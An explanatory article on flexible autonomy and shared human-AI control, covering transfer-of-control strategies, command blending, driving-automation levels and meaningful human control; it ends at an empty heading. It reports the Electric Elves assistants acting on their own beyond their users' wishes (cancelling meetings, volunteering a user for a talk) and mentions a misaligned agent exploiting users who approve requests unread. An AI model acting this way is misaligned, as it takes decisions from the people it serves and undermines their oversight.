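# Flexible autonomy and conflicting ethical priorities when people and AI share control

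## What flexible autonomy is and where ethical conflict enters

Under flexible autonomy, software sometimes acts alone and sometimes under close human direction, depending on the situation. A car that steers itself along a motorway and returns control to the driver at the exit works this way. So does an office assistant program that moves a routine appointment unprompted but asks its user before cancelling an important one. The idea belongs to multi-agent systems, the branch of computer science that studies how multiple decision-makers, human or artificial, act in a shared environment. Researchers in the field call each decision-maker an agent, although in everyday use the word now mostly means the software.

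Much of the subject is engineering, such as how to detect that a person should step in, how long a handover takes, and what the screen should show. An ethical question arises when the people affected by a decision would rank the options differently. If a car can't make both its passenger and a pedestrian as safe as possible, somebody's ranking will prevail, and moving control between a person and a program can change whose ranking that is.

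### Human-agent collectives

The review article *Human-Agent Collectives* (Jennings, Moreau and colleagues, 2014) treats flexible autonomy as a central problem for a new kind of system. A human-agent collective is a group of people and software agents who work together, each with their own aims. The lead can pass back and forth during a task, and members can join or leave. Earlier research mostly assumed that authority stayed where the designers had put it, with the user in charge and the program as a tool.

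Their extended example is the aftermath of a natural disaster. Rescue teams, aid organisations and local people all want to know which areas need attention, and several of them own drones or sensors. Two weeks after the Fukushima accident, for example, residents had more than 500 home-built Geiger counters running. Each morning the participants register who is available, what equipment they have and which tasks they prefer. A person or a program then drafts a plan. Responders may accept it, adjust a route or object that it omits a more important task, and the software replans until they agree.

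Control keeps shifting between people and machines once the plan is under way. The responders might send drones to photograph a district with orders not to disturb anyone until they finish. A drone still asks a person for help if it has to manoeuvre in a tight space to get its picture, and it interrupts if it finds something important. When the effort grows to hundreds of responders, the coordinators rely more on software to assign people and machines, but they take decisions back when they notice that it misjudges what tired people can still do. Jennings and colleagues raised, but did not answer, the question of when the user must hold control and when the software should be able to overrule the user.

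The scenario also contains a disagreement that no handover of control would resolve. After some days, the local volunteers work only in their own neighbourhoods, and other areas get too little help. Jennings and colleagues suggested incentives, such as double pay for urgent work elsewhere, which may well get the work done. But a volunteer who thinks that neighbours come first holds a view about duty, and extra pay does not change that view.

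### Switching, blending and supervising

Engineers have several ways to divide control between a person and a computer. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) takes its basic distinction, between traded and shared control, from earlier research on undersea robots. In traded control, or switching, the person and the computer take turns, as when an autopilot flies and then the pilot does. In shared control, or blending, both act at once. For example, a driver may feel the steering wheel push back against a turn, and both forces then affect the car's path. In supervisory control, an idea from the 1960s, the person is less directly involved, setting intermediate goals while the machine works out how to reach them.

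The simplest form of blending uses a weight. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes a coefficient that runs from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the robot does. According to *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026), research on remotely operated robot arms began with abrupt switching and has moved towards continuous weights like this.

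The choice of arrangement affects what happens when the person's decision conflicts with the machine's. Under switching, only one decision takes effect, and an investigator can later establish whose it was. Blending can produce an action that matches neither decision. If a driver steers left to pass a fallen cyclist while the software steers right, an even blend of the two commands sends the car straight ahead. Abbink and colleagues advise designers to model the robot's behaviour on human behaviour so that such conflicts stay rare, and to leave the person the time and ability to influence the robot when one occurs. There may not be enough time for this when a car is closing on a pedestrian.

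A person can also shape an outcome without touching the controls. In *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear*, Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues (2019) imagined two people carrying a table while a third calls out directions. The carriers control the table moment by moment, at what they call the operational layer. The third person works at the tactical layer, guiding the next move. The group may have made the strategic decisions, about where to take the table and why, before anyone lifted it. Many of the most important decisions in an automated car are strategic in this sense, because someone made them months before the journey.

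Someone must also have the right to change the arrangement itself. *A roadmap towards ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2015), a report from the French research project ETHICAA, describes three options. Under adaptive autonomy only the machine can change its degree of independence, under adjustable autonomy only the human operator can, and under mixed initiative either can.

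### The parties to a car's decision

SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides the common vocabulary for road vehicles. It sorts automation into six levels by the roles a design gives to the person and to the driving system (the software and sensors that drive). At Levels 0 to 2, a person drives and must watch the road, with no sustained help at Level 0 and help with both steering and speed at Level 2. At Level 3, the driving system does all the driving under limited conditions, but the person must respond to a takeover request, which is a call to resume driving within a set time. A Level 4 system does not need a person to take over within its limits, and a Level 5 system has no limits of place or conditions.

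The level depends on which feature is running, so one car can pass through several levels on a single trip. Levels also describe expected roles rather than actual conduct, so a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on is still the driver. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the scale because it acts only for a moment, so software can briefly override a driver without changing the level.

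The step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters most for responsibility. The driver stays responsible at Level 2, whereas the manufacturer is liable from Level 3 upwards, though national rules differ (S&P Global, *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving*, 2026). That liability, along with cost and weak demand, has made carmakers cautious about Level 3. BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from this year's revised 7 Series, and S&P Global expected Mercedes-Benz to do the same with two of its models. Both companies are bringing out more capable Level 2 systems instead. In private cars, software is therefore doing more of the driving while the human driver stays responsible.

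At least six parties have a part in what a car does when it meets a pedestrian.

| Party | What the party decides, and when | Risks injury in the encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Occupant | Drives or supervises at Levels 0–2; answers takeover requests at Level 3; at Levels 4–5 mainly chooses the trip | Yes |
| Driving system | Selects the manoeuvre while engaged at Levels 3–5 | No |
| Maker | Designs and updates the driving system beforehand | No |
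| Remote operator | Supports a Level 4 or 5 vehicle from a distance | No |
| Pedestrian | Only his or her own movements | Yes |
| Regulator | Sets the conditions for approval and use beforehand | No |

The remote operator is the newest of these. AVSC (2026), an industry safety consortium, published guidance in August on how to train and assess people for the job.

The pedestrian is a stakeholder, meaning someone whose interests the decision affects, whether or not they have any control, and here they have almost none. Boissier and colleagues call such people "unconscious users", who may not know that a machine is driving and have no way to tell it what they want. They are also not the car's teammates. The essay *Multi-Agent Systems*, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, points out that a self-driving car and the people it meets on the road have no overall goal in common.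 Theories of teamwork usually start from such a goal, which is missing here. An occupant who has control also stands to gain from using it selfishly, while the maker and the regulator decide a great deal but face no physical risk in the encounter.

### Which disagreements are ethical

People can share the same values and still want different manoeuvres. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, argue that each kind of disagreement needs its own response. Doubt about a fact calls for inquiry, rival plans call for deliberation, and a clash of interests may call for negotiation.

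Boissier and colleagues illustrate the difference with two agents who share control of an aircraft's altitude. In one case both want to fly at 5,000 feet, but one believes the plane is at 6,000 and the other believes it is at 4,000, so one descends while the other climbs. A reliable altimeter ends that conflict. In another case both know that the plane is at 4,000 feet, and one wants to go up to 6,000 while the other wants to go down to 2,000. No instrument will help them. (The report adds conflicts over a resource, such as two agents seizing the same control surface.)

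This classification omits disagreement about competence, which flexible autonomy often produces. The rescue coordinators who take decisions back from the software agree with its goals but doubt its ability. Tests and track records can resolve that doubt, and the remedy is usually to give control to the person or system that performs better.

*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) makes a similar separation in a mathematical model of human-agent collectives. The model measures how independent an agent's beliefs are of its supervisor's. It separately measures how far their objectives diverge, as the distance between the values they assign to each outcome. An agent could therefore hold exactly the same beliefs as its supervisor and still have different objectives.

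Not every conflict between objectives is ethical, since two pilots may simply prefer different altitudes. *Dealing with ethical conflicts in autonomous agents and multi-agent systems* (Belloni, Berger and colleagues, 2015), an earlier ETHICAA paper, describes ethical conflicts as ones in which several agents take part without central control, at least one person stands to lose some autonomy, and someone's responsibility is at stake. The later report by Boissier and colleagues replaced "autonomy" with privacy or dignity. Neither wording fits bodily injury well, although the project's own vehicle case involves a possible death.

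Belloni and colleagues identified four kinds of ethical conflict, which can overlap: within one agent whose rules contradict each other, between an agent and the principles of the system it belongs to, between an agent and its human operator or user, and among several agents, including people. In one of their cases, a failing drone must crash either on a village or on an outpost where the operator has relatives. The operator can overrule the software for reasons the software has no information about. In another, a diabetic patient wants sweets for once, and a monitoring program must either report this to the doctor or withhold the information. The patient and doctor may agree entirely about what sugar does, but they differ over how much the patient's freedom to choose should count against the patient's health.

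Belloni and colleagues saw no single right method for handling conflicts like these. An agent might delay, look for new information, give up a goal or pass the decision to someone else. Most of those options need time, which a scheduling program has but a moving car often lacks.

Boissier and colleagues also argue that the software faces no real dilemma, because its model of the situation and its criterion for choosing together determine what it does. The difficulty is for the people who supply the model and the criterion, since the model leaves things out and no single criterion can capture all the values involved.

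Only disagreements about values, not those about facts or competence, need ethical reconciliation. The three kinds are not always easy to separate. When a sensor cannot tell whether a shape is a child or a plastic bag, the choice of how sure the system must be before it brakes hard also determines who suffers from its mistakes.

### An invented example

Suppose a car with one occupant meets one pedestrian and can make any of three manoeuvres. The invented figures below give the risk of serious injury per million such encounters.

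| Manoeuvre | Occupant | Pedestrian | Total | Risk to the worse-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

A is safest for the occupant, B has the lowest total risk, and C has the lowest risk for the worse-off person. B is also safest for the pedestrian, so a selfish pedestrian and an impartial official trying to minimize injuries would both prefer it. Over a million encounters, choosing B instead of A would injure five fewer pedestrians and three more occupants.

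People might disagree about facts, such as whether the pedestrian's risk under A is really 6, as shown in the first row. If better measurement showed it to be 2, A would have the lowest total (3) and the lowest risk for the worse-off person (2), as well as being best for the occupant, so most of the disagreement would disappear. People might also disagree about competence, such as whether a human driver could carry out B in time. Trials comparing drivers with the software could settle that question.

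Suppose everyone accepts the table and trusts the software to perform all three manoeuvres. The occupant may still want A. Someone who gives both people's injuries equal weight will want B, and would prefer A only if they counted an injury to the occupant as more than five-thirds of an injury to the pedestrian. No fixed weighting of the two people's injuries makes C the best option. Its supporters give priority to whoever is worse off and reject adding up the injuries.

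There are five main views on how to settle such a dispute: a responsible person should have the final say, users should choose their own system's ethics, agents should negotiate for the people they serve, every system should follow one public rule, or the system should weigh everyone's risk. If users set the ethics, for example, one car might perform A and the next one C in front of the same pedestrian, who could not tell the cars apart.

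## How control passes between people and software

The five views differ on who or what should settle a conflict, but all require a way to pass a decision from one party to another in time to be useful. A detailed account of how to do this came from an office experiment that at first went badly.

In 2000 a research group at the University of Southern California gave its members software assistants as part of a system called Electric Elves. Each assistant, named Friday after Robinson Crusoe's servant, could reschedule its user's meetings, put the user forward to give a talk, order lunch and post the user's location on a web page. In *Electric Elves*, a retrospective that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) explain that they had set out to study how software agents coordinate with one another and had not expected trouble over when an agent should act alone.

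Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe how the first version worked. Whenever a decision came up, Friday asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. From the answers it learned two decision trees (branching sets of if-then rules), one for choosing the action and one for choosing who should decide. When the second tree gave the decision to the user, Friday asked and then waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues waited in the meeting room. The group therefore added a five-minute time limit, after which Friday acted by itself if the user had not answered.

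This version failed badly when it ran around the clock. One user's Friday cancelled his meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples. It also volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give. Another Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out and it had to make a choice. Yet another delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It was correctly applying a rule it had learned, but the rule did not account for the nuisance to everyone else.

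More training data might have fixed some of these problems. A more basic flaw was that the time limit returned the decision to Friday even when Friday was poorly equipped to make it. Friday also did not account for the harm a wrong cancellation would cause, and it did not plan ahead, so it could not determine that one long postponement would be better than dozens of short ones.

### Transfer-of-control strategies

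Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handover with a transfer-of-control strategy, a sequence of steps that the agent plans in advance. Each step either passes the decision to a person or program or changes the team's arrangements to allow more time, for example by postponing a meeting by 15 minutes. H stands for the human user, A for the agent and D for a delay, so H(5)A means that the user has up to five minutes to decide, after which the agent decides. Under HDA, the agent asks the user, postpones the meeting if no answer comes, and decides for itself if there is still no answer. Once the first version of Friday had its time limit, it used H(5)A for every decision it passed to a user, however important.

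To compare strategies, the agent needs an estimate of how good each party's decision would be, counting both the chance of a mistake and the harm a mistake would do. It needs the probability that each party will answer at any given moment, and the cost to the team of waiting. If it can buy time, it also needs to know what that costs and how much pressure it relieves. For the strategy of asking the human until time T and then acting, the expected utility is:

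EU(T) = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) · [Qₕ(t) − W(t)] dt + S(T) · [Qₐ(T) − W(T)]

Qₕ and Qₐ are the values of the human's and the agent's decisions. W(t) is the total loss from waiting until time t. The function p(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t, and S(T) is the probability that no answer has come by time T. The integral covers cases where the human answers in time, and the last term covers cases where the agent has to act. A step that gains time adds a loss of its own and returns W to its value at an earlier time.

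The agent then picks the strategy with the highest expected utility. Scerri and colleagues proved that no single strategy is best in every situation. The agent should eventually take a decision back if, at some point, the expected loss from further waiting exceeds the difference in quality between the human's decision and its own. But if the loss from waiting grows at a steady rate and the human is always equally likely to answer in the next moment, an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting, because its situation has not changed.

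They also generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers and computed the best strategy for each group. In 70% of cases, the best strategy involved more than one transfer of control. The agent usually did best to hand the decision to the most capable party and leave it there when waiting did little harm. If the harm from waiting rose very fast, it did best to give that party a brief chance to decide and then act itself.

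### An invented handover

Suppose a car comes to an obstruction, and its software can either choose a way past or ask the occupant to choose. The figures here are invented. The occupant's decision is worth 10 points and the software's is worth 6. The occupant's response time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 seconds, so the response rate is 0.2 per second however long the software has waited. Waiting t seconds subtracts 0.1t² points, so each second subtracts more than the one before.

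Acting alone yields 6, while asking and waiting indefinitely yields 5, because the average of t² under this distribution is 50 and 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 5. Asking with a time limit yields more than either.

| Time limit (seconds) | Chance that the human answers in time | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (act alone) | 0% | 6.00 |
| 2 | 33% | 7.01 |
| 4 | 55% | 7.25 |
| 6 | 70% | 7.11 |
| 8 | 80% | 6.82 |
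| No limit | 100% | 5.00 |

To see why 4 seconds is the best limit, imagine that t seconds have passed without an answer and the software can act now or wait a moment longer. In each further second the human answers at a rate of 0.2, and an answer is worth 4 points more than the software's own decision. Waiting therefore gains 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points per second. It costs 0.2t points per second, which is the slope of 0.1t². The gain exceeds the cost until t reaches 4. In general, the software should stop waiting when

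response rate × (Qₕ − Qₐ) = W′(T)

where W′(T) is the marginal cost of waiting, meaning the cost per second at time T. Differentiating the expected-utility formula and setting the result to zero gives the same condition.

The limit depends heavily on how quickly the person answers. If the human took 20 seconds on average, the software should wait only 1 second. The limit also depends on how the cost of waiting grows. At a steady 0.5 points per second, the gain of 0.8 always exceeds the cost, so the software should wait until the person answers, for an expected utility of 7.5. At a steady 1 point per second, it should not ask at all.

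The car might also buy time. Suppose that after 4 seconds of silence it can slow down, which returns the cost of waiting to its starting level. The software could then ask for another 4 seconds. From that point on, asking again is worth 7.25 and acting at once is worth 6, so slowing down pays if it costs less than about 1.25 points. (In a real car, measured takeover times would have to replace the invented 5 seconds.)

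### The second version of Electric Elves

The group rebuilt Friday's reasoning as a Markov decision process, a standard method of planning under uncertainty. The designer lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probabilities of what happens next and the value of the results. An algorithm then computes the best action for every situation. One meeting had 2,800 situations, which differed in details such as the time left and where the user was. The group estimated that users would answer in five minutes on average at a workstation and in an hour on a handheld device, and would take about two days to decide whether to give a talk.

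The best strategy depended heavily on these estimates. For a small meeting in which the user had an active role, when the user was in the office, acting alone scored 14.8, waiting indefinitely scored −277, and asking first scored 41.9. For a large meeting in which the user had a passive role, when the user was away from the department, asking first and acting alone both scored 14.6.

A wrong cancellation now carried a high penalty, so Friday asked before cancelling. The penalty for delaying the same meeting rose with each delay, and the designers made it infinite for the fourth, so Friday could not delay a meeting 50 times again.

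Ten people used the system between June and December 2000, and their assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half their meetings delayed or cancelled, and the assistants usually made at least half of the delays on their own. The assistants also ran seven auctions to choose speakers for research meetings. Software settled five, and a person settled the other two because of unusual circumstances, such as a first-time visitor.

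According to Scerri and colleagues, none of the earlier disasters happened again. Most of the remaining mistakes were questions put to the user a few minutes too soon. These results are encouraging, but the users were a small group that included the system's designers, and nobody ran a controlled comparison. Some users adapted to the software by arriving a minute or two early so that their Friday would not treat them as late and delay the meeting. Users also felt that several aspects of the system reduced their privacy, especially the public display of their location.

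Some users wanted more control over when Friday could act, so the designers let them impose safety constraints, which could forbid or require a situation or an action. Some users forbade Friday to move any meeting to lunchtime. Others required it to ask them in certain circumstances, such as when they were in their offices at the time of a meeting and knew they would answer. Friday had to obey every prohibition, however inconvenient the result, then satisfy as many requirements as it could, and only then maximise expected utility.

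Constraints could also rule out earlier actions in the plan. If every action in a situation was forbidden, Friday had to avoid any action that might lead there. Combining ten constraints from different users eliminated 1,180 of 2,760 situations. Friday still had many strategies left and had to choose among them by calculation.

In the tests, as the researchers raised the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting, Friday at first asked its user in more situations and then in fewer. When the penalty was low, Friday's own errors did little harm, so it had no need to ask. When the penalty was very high, a slow reply would have done too much harm, so Friday acted alone even though its decisions were poor. A car closing on a pedestrian is in much the same position. A designer who follows the formula will take the person out of the decision when the most is at stake. This is hard to reconcile with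 meaningful human control, which requires that a system respond to human reasons and that a person answer for what it does.

The model also assumes that any answer the user gives is correct, and it treats each decision in isolation. Scerri and colleagues acknowledge that a user who receives many requests at once will answer each one more slowly. A remote operator who supports several vehicles could have this problem.

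### Blending two commands

A transfer-of-control strategy gives the decision to one party at a time. Blending usually combines the two commands in a weighted average:

u = (1 − α) · h + α · r

Here h is the human's command, r is the robot's, u is the command the machine carries out, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the robot's command. *BlenDAgger* (2026), which presents a method for teaching robots through human corrections, uses this formula. Switching is the special case in which α is always 0 or 1.

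Designers have many ways of setting α. In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) make it depend on how far apart the two commands are, so that the robot has less influence when it disagrees with the operator. This makes cooperation smooth when the operator knows best. In a car, the same rule could give the most weight to a driver's worst mistakes, since those are likely to differ most from the software's commands.

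Averaging has a more basic flaw. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) points out that the average of two safe paths can be unsafe. The even blend that sends a car straight at a fallen cyclist is one example, and adjusting the weight does not reliably prevent the collision. As an invented example, suppose an obstruction extends 1 metre to either side of the centre line. The driver would pass 2 metres to the left of centre and the software 2 metres to the right. If α is the software's weight and the car is treated as a point, the blended path lies 4α − 2 metres to the right of centre. Any α between 0.25 and 0.75, which is half the possible range, causes a collision.

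Averaging the two commands can fail because the safe positions do not form one connected stretch of road. Some commands cannot be averaged at all. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) gives the example of a robot that can move only up or right. If the human's command is "up" and the machine's is "right", no command lies between them.

Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, uses two driving cases to show that a collision guard, which makes the software ignore any unsafe command from the person, is not enough. In the first, a driver who has been reading looks up, wrongly thinks the car is about to crash and jerks the wheel. Switching would give that driver full control, and plain blending would mix the jerk into the steering, but a guard keeps the car safe. In the second, the car has to merge into heavy traffic.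 The driver sees a gap, perhaps because another driver has made eye contact, but the software cannot find a route that it rates as safe enough, so the guard overrides the driver and the car stays where it is.

Trautman proposes that the software track several possible paths for the driver, itself and everyone nearby, then choose the most probable combination. In the merging case, the driver's command would lead it to adopt a path it had rated unlikely. These cases are thought experiments, so they show how blending can fail but not how often.

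Guler and colleagues leave the blending unchanged and filter the result. The filter looks for a movement close to the blended command that keeps the robot a set distance from every obstacle. They tested it on a robot arm in simulation and in a virtual-reality study with ten participants. The filter reduced the time the arm spent too close to obstacles without hurting performance, and participants said they felt safer and trusted the system more. It guarantees the set distance only approximately, because the solver meets the limits to within a numerical tolerance. They also note that such hard limits can be impossible to satisfy, and the system must then relax a limit or depart a long way from what the user wanted. Someone has to decide beforehand which limit a car should relax when it cannot keep a safe distance from both a pedestrian and a wall.

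Designers can avoid averaging by dividing the work into layers, with people making the larger decisions and software carrying them out. Wu, He and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Towards Autonomous Micromobility through Scalable Urban Simulation* with a simulated four-legged robot that had to travel about a kilometre through city streets. In the shared modes, software handled routine walking and navigation, while people made high-level decisions and stepped in when the situation looked risky. Full human control was the safest and had the fewest failed attempts to reach the goal, but it took the most human time. Full software control took the least human time, but it was the least safe and had the most failed attempts. The two shared modes fell in between. Better software would shrink the gap between human and software control, which would weaken the case for asking people to help.

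### Levels of autonomy for AI agents

Office agents now do far more than reschedule meetings, and their developers have to decide how often to involve the user. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose five levels, which are named after the user's role and, like the levels for road vehicles, are based on how roles are divided. They illustrate the differences by imagining the same agent at each level, with the same tools and the same request for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy.

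| Level | User's role | What the user does | What the agent does in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and makes the decisions | Suggests search terms and summarises pages on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over any part | Reads reports while the user analyses data |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and direction but cannot take over directly | Asks which research to explore further |
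| 4 | Approver | Signs off on important actions and helps when the agent is stuck | Asks for a password, then confirms the report's format |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, with only an emergency off-switch | Delivers a finished report |

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a choice the developer makes, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent may still have to consult its user before every step, and a simple one may run unattended on an easy task. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to act on an intention. A program that can only use a calculator has little agency, even if it runs all day without supervision.

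Under one proposal, a third party, such as a government agency or a non-profit organisation, would issue autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment. To get one, the developer would submit a working agent along with an "autonomy case", a structured argument with evidence that the agent stays at or below the stated level. The certifier would then run its own tests. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before working with the agent.

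The proposed test starts by giving the agent a set of tasks with no help. If it fails to reach a chosen standard, a standby user offers approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it succeeds. The least help it needs determines its level. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that autonomy is separate from capability. An agent that could do everything alone might be rated Level 5 even if its developer made it consult the user, while a weak agent might be rated Level 2 even if its developer let it run unsupervised. A certifier would also need to check when the agent actually stops to consult the user.

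Even an agent that stops to ask for approval may not be under much control. Feng and colleagues warn that at Level 4 users may approve requests without reading them, and that a misaligned agent, one whose objectives conflict with the user's, could take advantage of this. They add that a Level 4 agent that needs only a single click of approval to cause harm may be about as risky as a Level 5 agent.

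### Whose scale of value

The transfer-of-control model assumes that everyone shares one scale of value. Friday maximised the team's expected utility, which was reasonable for colleagues who all wanted the same meeting to go well, even if they disagreed about the time. The assumption does not fit a vehicle's occupant and a pedestrian, who do not share a goal in that way.

In the invented handover, the scores of 10 and 6 could be the occupant's. If asked, the occupant will choose the way past the obstruction that is best for the people in the car. A nearby pedestrian might score that decision at 5, while agreeing that the software's decision is worth 6. The quality gap on the pedestrian's scale is then −1, so asking would gain nothing even if the occupant could answer instantly. Asking for 4 seconds raises the expected utility from 6 to 7.25 on the occupant's scale and lowers it from 6 to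 about 4.49 on the pedestrian's. The results can differ in this way even if the two agree completely about how fast the occupant responds and what the occupant will do.

The safeguards do not settle this. Users of Electric Elves could constrain their own assistants, but a pedestrian has no such control over the agent in a car. An autonomy certificate describes what the user can do, so a pedestrian could not learn from it how the agent treats other people.

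Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function*, come closer to including others. They use trust scores to assign tasks to people and machines. Each member's score rises and falls with its performance and also reflects whether it keeps to the team's goals and ethical and legal limits. In their simulated maze, for example, an agent might stop to collect tokens for itself when the team needs everyone to get out quickly. They suggest treating each assignment as a contract between the agent that does the task and the agents it affects. That could work for a patrol or search team, whose members can talk beforehand, but a pedestrian would have only the seconds before a car arrives to agree to terms.

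A designer could instead combine the two scales, assuming that a point means the same on both. Let w be the weight on the occupant's scale and 1 − w the weight on the pedestrian's. The human's decision is then worth 5 + 5w, and the stopping rule gives a best time limit of 5w − 1 seconds. With equal weights, the software should wait 1.5 seconds. If w is one-fifth or less, the software should not ask the human. The 4-second limit is correct only when w is 1, which gives the pedestrian's scale no weight, so the limit is not the purely technical result it appeared to be.

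## The view that a responsible person should have the final say

Choosing how much weight to give the occupant's scale relative to the pedestrian's is a moral decision. On one view, only a person who understands what is at stake and will answer for the result should make such decisions. Software may gather the facts, draw up the options and carry out the choice, but a person must be able to change or refuse what it proposes.

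Much of the case for giving a person the final say is that people can answer for their decisions. Suppose a car's manoeuvre injures a pedestrian. If a person chose the manoeuvre, the pedestrian can demand a reason, and the person can give one, admit a mistake, pay compensation or go to prison. None of this works with software. Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) point out in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* that artificial agents have no legal position, so people have to be accountable for what the agents do. Someone who expects to take the blame also has a motive to find out beforehand what the car cannot do.

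People on the spot can also notice things that the designers left out. A driver may realise that a man by the kerb is about to run after his dog, a connection nobody trained the software to make. Some opponents of autonomous weapons, including the Holy See, go further and hold that a machine should never control whether a human being lives or dies, even if it makes better choices than people by every measure.

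### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners and diplomats used it without agreeing on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to define it precisely. They argue that having a person present is not enough, since an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on has very little control. They start from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold people responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone whose phobia keeps them from going outside to help a neighbour fails the first test, and a victim of brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this process to include the machines through which people act, and derive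 two conditions for meaningful human control.

The first is tracking. A system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the relevant facts, so that its behaviour would have changed to match if either had been different. They illustrate a failure with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but did so by detecting the snow behind the wolves. A driving system that had learned to brake for painted crossings rather than for people would fail in the same way, even if it had never hit anyone. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts tracking with control in classical engineering, which depends on a causal link such as a hand on the wheel. Tracking depends on whether the car's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons.

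The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible. This person need not be acting when the harm occurs. A drunk driver, for example, may be incapable of responsible choice during a crash, but the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

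The same person has to meet both parts of the tracing condition. Suppose a car's engineers know that its cameras work badly in low sun, but assume that the driver will be watching. The driver accepts the duty to watch, but the advertising has convinced him that the cameras always work. No one in this case both understands the car and feels responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this a responsibility gap, and their own example involves programmers and military commanders.

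### Four properties for designers

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) turned the two conditions into four properties that engineers can work on. One of their test cases is a car that can usually complete a whole trip by itself, which its maker stresses in advertising. The driver must still supervise the car constantly, but the car does not check whether the driver is doing so.

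- **A moral operating domain.** Carmakers already specify the roads and weather in which a driving system can work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want them to specify where it ought to work as well. (A hammer can serve as a weapon, but that is not an acceptable use.)
- **Compatible pictures of the situation.** The driver and the software must not each assume that the other is in charge. The designers must also decide what the software needs to represent about a pedestrian, which might be only position and path, or also age and intentions.
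- **Ability and authority to match responsibility.** People should answer only for what they have the authority to control, and have authority only over what they are able to control. A driver who has lost track of the traffic may have final authority over the car and still be unable to use it.
- **Links between the system's actions and human decisions.** People who make morally important choices should know at the time that they are responsible for them. Afterwards, an investigator should be able to work back from any outcome to the choices that led to it, which requires records of design decisions as well as driving data.

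The driver in the test case has responsibility and authority but may well lack ability, because a car that encourages inattention also makes it harder to step in. Experiments would have to show whether drivers can respond in time. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues regard all four properties as necessary but not sufficient, and as matters of degree. They set no threshold, so a designer can use the list to show that one car gives people more control than another, but not that either gives them enough.

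### One decision under three arrangements

Van der Waa and colleagues tested three ways of dividing moral decisions between a person and software. Seven health professionals in the Netherlands worked through a simulated pandemic, sending patients to intensive care, to an ordinary ward or home. The three arrangements differ in how they would handle a case where two patients have severe symptoms and there is one intensive-care bed. One patient is 45 and has no children, and the other is 70 and has children.

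Under decision support, the software shows each patient's chances of survival and recommends a placement, and the professional decides who gets the bed.

The other two arrangements used the professional's own values. A questionnaire asked whether age, profession, gender or family situation should affect priority. The software gave each patient 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average and 1 for mild, then added or subtracted 0.25 for each preference the professional stated. Patients with at least 2.5 points qualified for intensive care. If the professional favours people under 60 and people with children, each of the two imagined patients gains 0.25 for one preference and loses 0.25 for the other, so both end with 3 points.

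Under dynamic task allocation, the software treats this tie as a moral decision and passes both patients to the professional. It continues to place other patients itself, though the professional can take over any of those decisions. Under supervised autonomy, the software gives the bed to whichever patient arrived first. The professional can watch and ask for an explanation but cannot intervene during the session, and can only change the questionnaire answers before the next one. The tie-breaking rule did not come from the professional, because the questionnaire had no question about whether order of arrival should count.

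The professionals felt most in control under decision support, and five of the seven ranked it first. But when the software's advice differed from their own opinion, many took this as a sign to change their minds. They assumed that the advice reflected what doctors in general would do, and one said that the other doctors probably knew best. The researchers had based the advice on the choices of ten people who were not experts, so many of the professionals were deferring to people with less training even though they had the final say.

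Dynamic allocation was faster, but most participants found it hard to keep an overview, partly because the software filled beds that they might need. Supervised autonomy made them uncomfortable, and they did not feel responsible for its decisions, even though it applied values they had stated themselves. The study had seven participants, who all tried the arrangements in the same order, so it provides only tentative evidence of these effects and no reliable estimate of their size.

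The results are a problem for anyone who wants a responsible person behind a car's decisions. Van der Waa and colleagues consider decision support unsuitable when a decision must be made faster than a person can respond, and dynamic allocation also needs time for a handover. When a car suddenly encounters a pedestrian, the remaining option is something like supervised autonomy, in which people state their values beforehand. Participants felt least responsible under that arrangement.

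### Which person?

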